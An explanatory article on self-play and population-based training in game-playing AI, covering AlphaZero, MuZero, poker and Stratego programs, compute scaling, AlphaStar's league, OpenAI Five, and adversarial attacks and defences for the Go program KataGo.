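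This selection is much milder than in the proposal. The gate determined only which network generated the training data. When a network failed the test, training continued from its weights rather than from a copy of the winner's, and the updated network was tested again 1,000 updates later.

AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, dropped the gate. It kept one network, updated it continually and always generated games with the latest weights (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*). In Go, it won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

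Removing the gate was only one of several changes that could have affected the 61% figure. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetry of the Go board to turn each position into eight training examples, and AlphaZero didn't, which put it at a disadvantage. But AlphaZero trained on twice as many positions per update for the same number of updates. It also had far more hardware, with 5,000 TPUs generating games and 16 newer ones training the network. Its Go run took 13 days.

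The comparison shows that self-play can reach this level in Go without any selection between versions. It does not show whether a gate would have made AlphaZero somewhat better or worse, but the large gains came from search and from gradient updates, the small changes to the weights that reduce the loss. The result also did not depend on picking a lucky run, since all of AlphaZero's independent training runs performed similarly.

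In chess, AlphaZero trained for about nine hours and surpassed Stockfish, a world champion program, after four. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, a score of about 57% with draws counted as half a win. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it trained for about 12 hours and won 91.2% of its games against the champion program Elmo. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, but the two ran on different kinds of chip, so these speeds don't measure how much computation each program used.

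### One method, separate players

Silver and colleagues used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, changing only the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for the size of updates. But they trained a separate network for each game from random weights, so nothing the chess network learned carried over to the shogi network. The method was general, but each trained player could play only its own game. The researchers also had to supply each game's rules and decide how to encode its board and moves.

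*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removed part of that dependence on the rules. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, while MuZero's search uses a learned function. One part of MuZero's network turns the observed board into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward from a hidden state and a possible move. A third takes any hidden state and gives move probabilities and a forecast of the result, as in AlphaZero. Training only requires these predictions to be accurate for five moves ahead, and the hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

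MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, using a somewhat smaller network for each evaluation. In Go, its learned model still worked well in searches of ten seconds per move, though searches during training took only about a tenth of a second. MuZero also set a record average on 57 Atari games. These are single-player games, so its search and learned model were useful even without an opponent.

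MuZero still relied on a simulator during training. It tried out possible moves inside its network, but it played its training games on a simulator of the real game, which returned the next position after each move and the correct result at the end. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the method doesn't directly address games of imperfect information such as poker.

### Poker

AlphaZero's search does not work in games with hidden information. In chess, the value of a position depends only on what happens next, but in poker, the value of a bet also depends on which hands the opponent thinks the bettor might hold, and therefore on what the bettor would have done with other cards. For example, if a player bets only with good hands, opponents soon learn to fold.

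The poker programs of the late 2010s dealt with this using counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). Two simulated players play each other repeatedly. At every decision, the algorithm records each action's regret, meaning how much more the player would have earned by choosing that action. It then shifts play towards actions with high regret. If a player in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock against paper and loses a point, paper would have been better by 1 and scissors by 2. Under a standard rule, the player would then choose paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. As in fictitious play, it is the players' average strategies that approach a Nash equilibrium.

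The program DeepStack combined CFR with a neural network. According to *DeepStack* (2017), the network for the later part of a hand was trained on solutions to 10 million randomly generated poker situations. During play, the program used CFR to look a limited distance ahead and the network to estimate the value of what came after. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) points out that this approach comes closer to a true equilibrium as the network's estimates improve. Libratus, which also used CFR, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

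In DeepStack, the competition took place inside the solver, and the network learned the solver's answers. The network therefore didn't improve over generations of games against itself, and no better player replaced a worse one.

This approach requires much more computation as the number of possible hidden states grows. A player in Texas hold'em can hold any of 1,326 hands. In the board game Stratego, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, and more than 10^33 arrangements are possible.

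### Stratego and the return of simple self-play

DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, uses a modified learning process instead of search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that it adds a penalty to the reward whenever a policy moves away from a reference policy. The penalty makes self-play settle on a single fixed point instead of circling it. That point isn't an equilibrium of the original game, so the method makes it the new reference and repeats the process.

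Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. Starting from a reference of 99.9% heads for both players, the procedure first reached a fixed point of about 90% heads for one and 26% for the other. Repeating it leads to the equilibrium.

DeepNash played Stratego at an expert level, but not a superhuman one. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online platform with many strong players, and placed third in its ranking.

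Later work raised the question of whether such special methods are needed. Policy-gradient methods are the standard, simple alternative. They directly raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Many researchers had assumed that these would fail in games of hidden information unless they also kept old policies or tracked regrets. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point to three ingredients that successful versions share. In one of them, called magnetic mirror descent, each new policy π maximises

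expected reward − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, current policy)

KL measures how different two sets of probabilities are. The first penalty keeps the policy π near a reference ρ, typically random play, so that the policy stays unpredictable. The second limits how far the policy can move in one update. Common general-purpose methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), contain similar terms.

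Rudolph and colleagues tested seven algorithms on five games: a bluffing game with dice, and versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games are small enough to compute exploitability exactly, yet each has millions of distinct situations a player can face. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings three times each, then ran the best five ten more times each, for 7,000 runs in total. No method based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR outperformed the policy-gradient methods. PSRO, the method that keeps a growing population of old policies, did poorly in three of the five games.

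This counts against the idea that a stored population is always necessary, but it isn't conclusive, as Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge. They used the original version of PSRO, although dozens of variants exist, and stopped every run at 10 million steps, when preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms were still improving. They had also predicted the result before tuning the competing methods, so they published all the runs and the code.

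The result now has some theoretical support. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proved that a method of this kind approaches an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. The guarantee applies to the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last one.

Ataraxos used the approach in Stratego again. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) began training with large updates and a strong penalty for predictability, then gradually reduced both. When they reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play became predictable, it stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit.

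Ataraxos also brings back search. A separate network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, having been trained on self-play games in which their identities are known. For each move, Ataraxos samples many possible arrangements of those pieces, plays candidate moves forward 40 turns using its own policy for both sides, and then adjusts its choice with one more update like those used in training.

Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player ever, played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer could look for weaknesses between games while the program stayed fixed, which made this a harder test than a normal match. But the test involved only one person and 20 games, and it doesn't measure exploitability. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. A program built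 with the same techniques also beat three leading players at Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego.

The main training run used 163 million games and took one week on 16 H100 GPUs. Training the whole system cost a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues put the compute cost at about 1/500 of DeepNash's, with 1/30 as many games. The improvement came from a better learning rule, search and a faster simulator, not from adding more competitors.

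*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result in an online strategy game with hidden information. They trained their agent with plain policy gradients and rewarded only wins and losses. After seven days on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They deployed a running average of the network's weights, which was consistently stronger than the latest weights. This averaging blends successive versions instead of using a gate to choose between them, much as Pollack and Blair moved their network 5% of the way towards a challenger.

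### How strength grows with computing power

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much additional computing power improves self-play in Hex, a game where two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and compared the best ones with a program that plays perfectly on all of those boards.

Between random and perfect play, the best achievable rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, then leveled off at perfect play. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

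Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did the same for Connect Four and for Pentago, a game of making lines of five on a board with rotating quarters. They write the expected score of a player trained with compute C₁ against one trained with C₂ as

expected score = 1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α)

A tenfold increase in compute then adds 400α Elo points. The formula assumes that each player's network is the best size for its compute budget.

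| Game | α | Elo gain per tenfold compute | Expected score with 2× compute | Expected score with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 500 | 71% | 95% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 78% |

Only the ratio of the two budgets matters, so each gain of the same size requires several times the budget of the last. Neumann and Gros couldn't explain why Hex has a steeper slope, but they suggest the choice of game or network design may be responsible.

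Jones offers a toy model that roughly reproduces the Hex result. Two players each draw as many random numbers as their compute allows, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the other wins exactly two thirds of the time. The players don't learn anything; they only keep the best of many tries. Jones says the match with Hex may be a coincidence, and an α of 0.55 in the other two games doesn't fit the model. If the model did describe what the networks do, it would be a strong argument for selection.

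In Connect Four, agents stopped improving when they came within about 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. In Pentago, they stopped near the level of a benchmark player with access to a database of optimal moves. Both are direct observations of the ceiling that theory predicts for a fixed game.

Nobody has a perfect player for full-size Go or chess, so a flat training curve there is harder to interpret. The curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have long tails with little improvement. Neumann and Gros suggest that the networks may have been up to 100 times too small for the compute used to train them. That estimate is speculative because it extends a rule from small games and simple networks to much larger games and a different network design. But it is a reason not to take the flat tails as evidence that the programs were near perfect play.

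Larger networks don't always play better. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros report that in checkers and in Oware, an African board game, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the fall wasn't caused by agents reaching the game's maximum possible strength.

Neumann and Gros trace the decline to the self-play data. In both games, many lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so late positions appear unusually often in training. The larger networks became more accurate on these late positions and less accurate on the early ones, which matter more. A program that produces its own training data can therefore use additional capacity to improve on positions that matter less.

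### What the games supply

AlphaGo Zero needed no human examples, but it needed the exact rules of Go. Its search used them to list the legal moves, compute the position after each move, and score finished games.

Self-play in Go also needed a clear result for every game. Human scoring isn't well defined when a game stops before the territorial boundaries are settled, which happens often between beginners and constantly between networks that play at random. DeepMind therefore used a version of the scoring rules that works for any final position, and ended every game after at most 722 moves. Every game then produced a win or a loss without human judgment. Winning was also the actual goal, so a higher win rate couldn't come from satisfying a faulty measure.

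Finally, these methods need a huge number of games. Sokota and colleagues designed their Stratego simulator to process roughly 10 million board updates per second, and the Generals.io simulator reaches over 40 million frames per second on one GPU. Because these simulators are exact, a policy that wins in one also wins in the real game, at least against similar opponents. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim about wider uses to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

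The training run completed about 270 games per second for a week, while the 20 games against Niemeijer took three weeks. Tasks that have to happen in real time, or whose outcomes a person has to assess, produce results at a rate much closer to that of the games against Niemeijer.

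## Populations and leagues of competing agents

AlphaZero reached its level in Go with a single network and no selection between versions, but board games are unusually well suited to this approach. In other settings, training may be unstable, strategies may counter one another in cycles, and the best way to set up the learning process may not be known in advance. Selection might help there by tuning that process, keeping agents from forgetting what they have learned, supplying varied opponents, or raising the highest level that training can reach. Between 2017 and 2019, DeepMind trained populations of agents in two video games, and OpenAI trained a single line of agents in a third.

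### Copying the best networks and altering their settings

Training sets a network's weights, but people have to choose the settings of the training itself, called hyperparameters. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. A common way to choose hyperparameters is random search, which means training many networks with different random settings and keeping the best one at the end. This wastes a whole run on each network with bad settings, and each network usually keeps the same settings throughout, even if it would learn better with large updates early on and small ones later.

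Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, moved the selection into the training run. In the version they found most reliable, each network in the population repeats four steps:

1. Train for a while in the usual way, with its own settings.
2. Compare its recent performance with that of all the other networks.
3. If it ranks in the bottom 20%, copy the weights and settings of a network picked at random from the top 20%.
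4. After copying, multiply each setting by either 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random.

Suppose 20 networks are learning the same game with different learning rates. After a few million steps, each of the four lowest-ranked networks copies the weights and learning rate of one of the top four, chosen at random, and then raises or lowers that rate by 20%. For example, the network in 18th place, with a learning rate of 0.0010, copies the one in second place, with a rate of 0.0005, and continues training at 0.0006 or 0.0004. The other 16 networks carry on unchanged. If the lower rate works better, the copy will climb the ranking and be copied in turn. After ten 20% cuts in a row, the learning rate in that line of descent is about 11% of its starting value, so this process can produce a learning-rate schedule that nobody specified.

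Jaderberg and colleagues compared this method with random search, using equal numbers of networks and training steps. On 15 tasks in simulated 3D worlds, the best agent averaged 93% of human performance with random search and 106% with this method. The scores were 147% and 181% on four Atari games, and 36% and 39% on six small StarCraft II exercises. The method also slightly improved a translation network whose settings had already been extensively tuned, raising its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.30 to 22.65.

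Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and sometimes worse results. Between 20 and 40 networks were enough for consistent gains, and larger populations added little. Copying both weights and settings worked better than copying either alone. Letting the settings change during training also worked better than fixing them at the population's final values for a whole run, so the benefit came from more than finding one good set of values.

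Each of these networks trained on its own copy of the task, and they competed only by having their scores compared, not by playing each other. Gradient descent trained the networks, while the program selected which partly trained ones to develop further and with what settings. It selected them by current performance alone, so a small population can settle on an early leader and lose the variety it needs to find something better.

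### Capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) had a population of agents play one shared game, a version of Quake III Arena (1999) in which two teams each guard a flag. A player scores by carrying the enemy's flag to its own base, and can tag opponents to send them back to theirs. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins. Each game used a newly generated map, and the agents received only the pixels on their screen and their game points.

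Thirty agents trained at the same time. The system drew the teammates and opponents for each game from this population, favouring agents with similar Elo ratings so that the result was uncertain enough for the agents to learn from it.

Winning alone gave too little guidance, because a game contains thousands of actions and only one result. Agents that trained on wins and losses alone learned nothing. The game also awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, and each agent had its own weighting w of these events. Training then ran on two levels:

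learning: choose actions to maximise the expected sum of γ^t · w(ρ_t)

selection: choose w and the training settings to maximise the probability that the team wins

Here ρ_t stands for the points received at time t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning handled the first level and population-based training the second. Early in training, the agents gave a high weight to picking up the enemy flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. People still set the ultimate goal and the list of events, but selection determined which intermediate steps to reward at each stage.

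The human opponents in the main tournament had experience with first-person games but weren't professionals. On maps new to both sides, teams of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won only about 5% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues then let two professional games testers play one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours. The testers could talk to each other and look for weaknesses, but they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

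The agents had an advantage partly because they reacted to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48%. Humans were much better at long range, however. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than humans did.

The strongest comparison agents, whose rewards researchers had tuned by hand, levelled off below strong human players. The full agents also had a new network design with a memory and two timescales, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Jaderberg and colleagues list greedy selection and the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as limitations of their method.

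### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player sees only what their own units can see. At every step, a player has about 10^26 possible actions. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units. Many strategies form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepMind's AlphaStar dealt with this. The researchers began with imitation, training networks on 971,000 recorded games to predict what human players did next. These networks already ranked above 84% of human players. Twelve agents started from them and then trained for 44 days by reinforcement learning. At intervals, the system saved a frozen copy of each agent, and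 almost 900 of these copies built up into a league of past players. The twelve agents had different roles:

- The three main agents, one for each race, were the ones that DeepMind wanted to become strong. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against all past players in the league. The remaining 15% went to past main exploiters and to old main agents that they could no longer beat. Main agents never started over.
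- The three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. Once one of them won more than 70% of its games against all three, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter started over from the imitation network.
- The six league exploiters trained against every past player, in search of strategies that nobody in the league could answer. They added copies on a similar rule, and each time had a 25% chance of starting over.

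Fictitious play would give each past player an equal share of the games, which wastes many of them on opponents that the agent beats almost every time. AlphaStar weighted its past opponents instead. If x is the share of games that an agent wins against some past player, the chance of facing that player is proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where p is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose an agent beats three past players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it meets them in 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. A rare but dangerous counter-strategy therefore gets plenty of attention, whereas an average over hundreds of opponents would hardly register it. Very hard opponents can also waste games, so main exploiters and struggling main agents used the weight x(1 − x), which favours opponents near their own level.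 In the same example, the shares become 18%, 50% and 32%.

DeepMind tested the final agents under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online matchmaking service. The agents played through a human-like camera view and could execute at most 22 actions every five seconds. They won 25 of 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other two races, and were rated above 99.8% of roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) presents the program as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. About 180 players were at or above its level, so AlphaStar was an expert but not superhuman. Vinyals and colleagues also note that anonymous matches don't measure how it would fare against someone who could play it repeatedly.

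In December 2018, an earlier version had won all ten games of two matches against professionals. But it had looser limits on its actions and no camera restriction, and one of the two professionals wasn't playing his usual race. A prototype with the camera restriction then lost a follow-up game.

### What the league added, and what the human games added

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each part contributed in a smaller setup, with one map, one race and a shorter training run. They rated every version against the same pool of test agents, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

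| What varied | Version | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of opponents | All past players, equally often | 1,143 |
| | Past players, hardest most often | 1,273 |
| | Latest copy only | 1,519 |
| | Half latest copy, half hardest past players | 1,540 |
| Members of the league | Main agents only | 1,540 |
| | Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 |
| | All three roles | 1,824 |
| Use of human games | None | 149 |
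| | Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| | Imitation as a starting point | 1,020 |
| | Also a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| | Also rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Plain self-play was almost as strong as the mixture that included past players, which led by 21 points, equivalent to winning about 52% of games on this scale. But agents trained by plain self-play forgot more about how to beat their earlier versions. Vinyals and colleagues measured each agent's win rate against whichever of its own past versions was hardest for it to beat, averaged over the training run. With plain self-play it was 46%, so the agent typically lost more often than it won against some earlier version of itself. Adding past players raised it to 71%.

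Exploiters contributed more to strength. The full league was 284 points above main agents alone, which corresponds to winning about 76% of games. That figure may overstate the gain, because the test pool included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, and agents that had trained with exploiters were better prepared for such opponents. But other evidence also suggests that the league made the main agents more robust. Over the 44-day run, the main exploiters beat them less often, and the main agents did better against a separate set of agents built around particular human strategies.

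*Pick Your Battles* offers a mathematical reason why the choice of opponents matters in a game like this. In it, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) consider a game where only skill counts, so that agent v's result against agent w is σ(f(v) − f(w)), with f an agent's skill and σ a function that rises as the skill gap grows. The direction in which v's weights should change to do better against w is then

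σ′(f(v) − f(w)) · ∇f(v)

The factor σ′ is positive and changes only the size of the step, while the direction, ∇f(v), is the same for every opponent. A small step that improves the agent against one opponent therefore improves it against all of them. In a game with cycles, the directions conflict. Training against rock pushes an agent towards paper, which makes it worse against scissors, and when it trains against an even mixture, the pushes can cancel out. Garnelo and colleagues therefore recommend giving different members of a population different opponents, since agents that all face the same opponents share an objective and have little pressure to specialise.

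In AlphaStar's league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Part of the difference arises because nine of the twelve agents in training were exploiters. Still, newer main agents consistently beat older ones, while exploiters accounted for most of the cycles.

The human games made a much larger difference than the league. Without the human games, the agent scored 149, below the game's "very easy" computer opponent at 418. Starting from imitation wasn't enough either, because reinforcement learning then added only 84 points to the score from imitation alone. Most of the later gain came from continuing to keep the agent's play close to that of humans.

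The difficulty of exploration explains much of this. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it switches to aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. Finding a good air strategy by chance would take a precise sequence of thousands of actions. Opponents can exploit a weakness only with strategies that some agent has already discovered, and human replays gave the league many strategies to start with. A far longer run might discover these strategies without human replays, but nothing in these short runs suggests that it would.

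### OpenAI Five: one line of agents

OpenAI reached a higher level relative to humans with a much simpler arrangement. Its program, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one character, try to destroy a building in the other team's base. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained a single network and used copies of it to control all five characters on a team. The network played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The training used no exploiters and no imitation of human games. The researchers wrote a reward function by hand, which gave credit for things like collecting resources, and they found this guidance important.

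OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but its opponents abandoned 3,140 of them, often because they were losing. It won 99.0% of the games that were finished. Its 42 losses came against 29 of the 3,193 teams, so some teams beat it more than once.

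These results apply to a reduced version of Dota 2 in which players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. That left about 4.9 million ways to set five heroes against five others, compared with about 2 × 10^16 in the full game. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once, and used hand-written rules to choose what the heroes bought. The program received the state of the game all at once as data, while a human has to click around the map to see it. The program's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the 250 typical of humans.

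OpenAI Five shows that an agent trained without a league can beat world champions at a complicated game with hidden information. The smaller hero pool probably helped by removing many counter-strategies. OpenAI also randomly varied the heroes and their purchases during training, which exposed the agent to many situations without a varied population of opponents. Comparing OpenAI Five with AlphaStar can't isolate the effect of the league, because the games, restrictions and sources of guidance all differed.

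During the ten months, OpenAI's engineers changed the game version, the network or the training process more than twenty times, transferring the learned weights each time. Berner and colleagues then trained a new agent, Rerun, from random weights, using only the final setup. Rerun needed about 20% of the computing power used to train OpenAI Five, beat its final version in over 98% of games, and was still improving when they stopped training it. The original agent had levelled off lower, although both trained by essentially the same kind of self-play. Its plateau therefore came from its training history, and a better setup was enough to exceed it without changing how the opponents were organised.

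### A team of chess players

If a single self-play agent settles into one style, a group with different styles might find moves that it misses. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested this in chess. They trained several versions of AlphaZero within one network, using an extra input to indicate which player's turn it was to act. One player cared only about the result of the game. For each of the others, the reward was

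λ · (result of the game) + (1 − λ) · (reward for playing differently)

The second part depends on where a player's pieces tend to stand. It pushes the player away from its most similar teammate with a force proportional to 1 − (d/ℓ)³, where d is the distance between their styles and ℓ is a target distance. The force falls to zero at the target and turns negative beyond it, pulling the players back together. This pull stops them from becoming different merely by playing badly.

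The players developed different pawn structures and opening preferences. As a group, they solved twice as many hard puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero, including positions designed to confuse chess programs. Some of that gain would come from a group getting more attempts than one player, but the diverse group also solved more puzzles than a more uniform group did.

The benefit was smaller in ordinary play, where the best member of the team was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, an expected score of about 54%. Choosing the most suitable player for each opening raised the lead to 50 points, or about 57%. Zahavy and colleagues also tried different rules for matching players with opponents during training, but the results were inconclusive. The gains therefore seem to come from rewarding different styles and choosing among them afterwards, which did not require removing any player from the team.

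### What selection does

Only population-based training and capture the flag used the proposal's method of replacing weak agents with altered copies of strong ones. In both, the method tuned the learning process. The evidence that it helps with this is good, because the comparison with random search held the number of networks and training steps fixed. People can also do this tuning. OpenAI's engineers adjusted the setup by hand and went back to earlier versions when necessary, which is one reason 180 days of actual training took ten months.

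To prevent forgetting, a training system has to keep old agents that pruning would discard. AlphaStar's league kept its old players and had the main agents play again against the ones that still beat them. Pruning would also have damaged the league's supply of opponents. A successful exploiter might rely on a single trick that defeats the main agents but lose to many other players, so a rule that kept only the agents with the best overall records would tend to discard it. The league kept its exploiters varied by assigning them roles and resetting them after they succeeded.

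The evidence that a league can ultimately become stronger than a single self-play agent is weak. Showing this would require giving both the same computing power and training them until they stopped improving, and none of these experiments did so. AlphaStar's ablations stopped early, and Rerun was still improving without a league. The chess team's lead of 30 to 50 points shows that AlphaZero had room to improve, but not that a single player with more training couldn't have made the same gain. AlphaStar's league did produce a stronger agent with fewer weaknesses for a given amount of training, in a game where human replays had already supplied most of the strategies.

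## Tests that look for weaknesses in superhuman players

A program's results against its usual opponents can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a Go program always loses from a type of position that comes up in one game in 10,000. Fixing this weakness would raise its rating against an equal opponent by less than a tenth of an Elo point, too little for any realistic match to detect. But an opponent who can steer 97% of games into that type of position will win at least 97% of all games. Average strength weights each position by how often the usual opponents reach it, while exploitability depends only on the opponent best suited to beat the program. Self-play has the same bias as average strength, because a program learns mostly from positions that come up often in its own games.

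Researchers have studied the weaknesses of superhuman players most closely in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns in the AlphaZero style. KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that it lost 2–1 in July 2026 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, but Shin had a two-stone head start and had prepared for months. He said that even with that advantage, he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently. Before the match, he had said that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

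### Training an attacker against KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program for the sole purpose of beating one fixed version of KataGo. The attacker also combined a neural network with tree search, but its training differed from self-play in three ways:

- It played its training games against the frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
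- When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. In ordinary self-play, a program assumes that the opponent will choose as it would itself.
- It started with random weights against an early, weak KataGo that used no search. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, the researchers switched to a later version of KataGo or gave KataGo more search.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't inspect its weights. Anyone with a copy of a commercial Go program has about the same access.

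Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won on a scoring technicality. KataGo passed while some of the attacker's stones were still inside KataGo's territory, and under the computer rules KataGo used, that territory earned no points. After the researchers patched KataGo so it couldn't pass too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

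They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, which found a weakness unrelated to passing. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the group but doesn't take them. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

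The second attacker used about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 search simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond the best humans. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, KataGo's average score in those 1,000 games was about −0.95. If each side took each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability at that level of search was therefore at least about 0.95, close to the worst possible value of 1.

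More search helped KataGo only a little. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million simulations per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. At the higher setting, a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned the method from the attacker's game records. Playing without computer help on a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. With that head start, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Shin, the strongest player in the world, needed a two-stone head start against a later version of KataGo.

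The attacker plays Go badly. It loses to amateurs, and when the researchers put it on a public server for a month, novices beat it too. So KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Under the spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues, such cycles become rare among strong players. This cycle doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because the attacker isn't a strong player. But even if cycles are rare among strong players, a strong player can still lose to a weak opponent that uses the right trick.

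Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but an ordinary player of its strength would win none. People have since used the ring attack by hand against both programs and two others, FineArt and Sai.

KataGo is still superhuman against opponents who try to play good Go, even though people who know this method can beat it. The tests favoured the attacker in one respect, because KataGo's network stayed fixed and couldn't learn from its losses. A human professional who lost a large ring of stones this way would probably be more careful in the next game.

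### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began retraining the program against the attack in December 2022. He started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way, and that share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other forms of the ring. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023, even when the network used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against retrained networks, using about half the computing power of its original training. After that, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 simulations per move.

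Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* with two later KataGo networks and two further defences. They trained new attackers against each defended program, usually starting from an existing attacker.

| Defended program | Attacker | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New version of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
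| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer-based program | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

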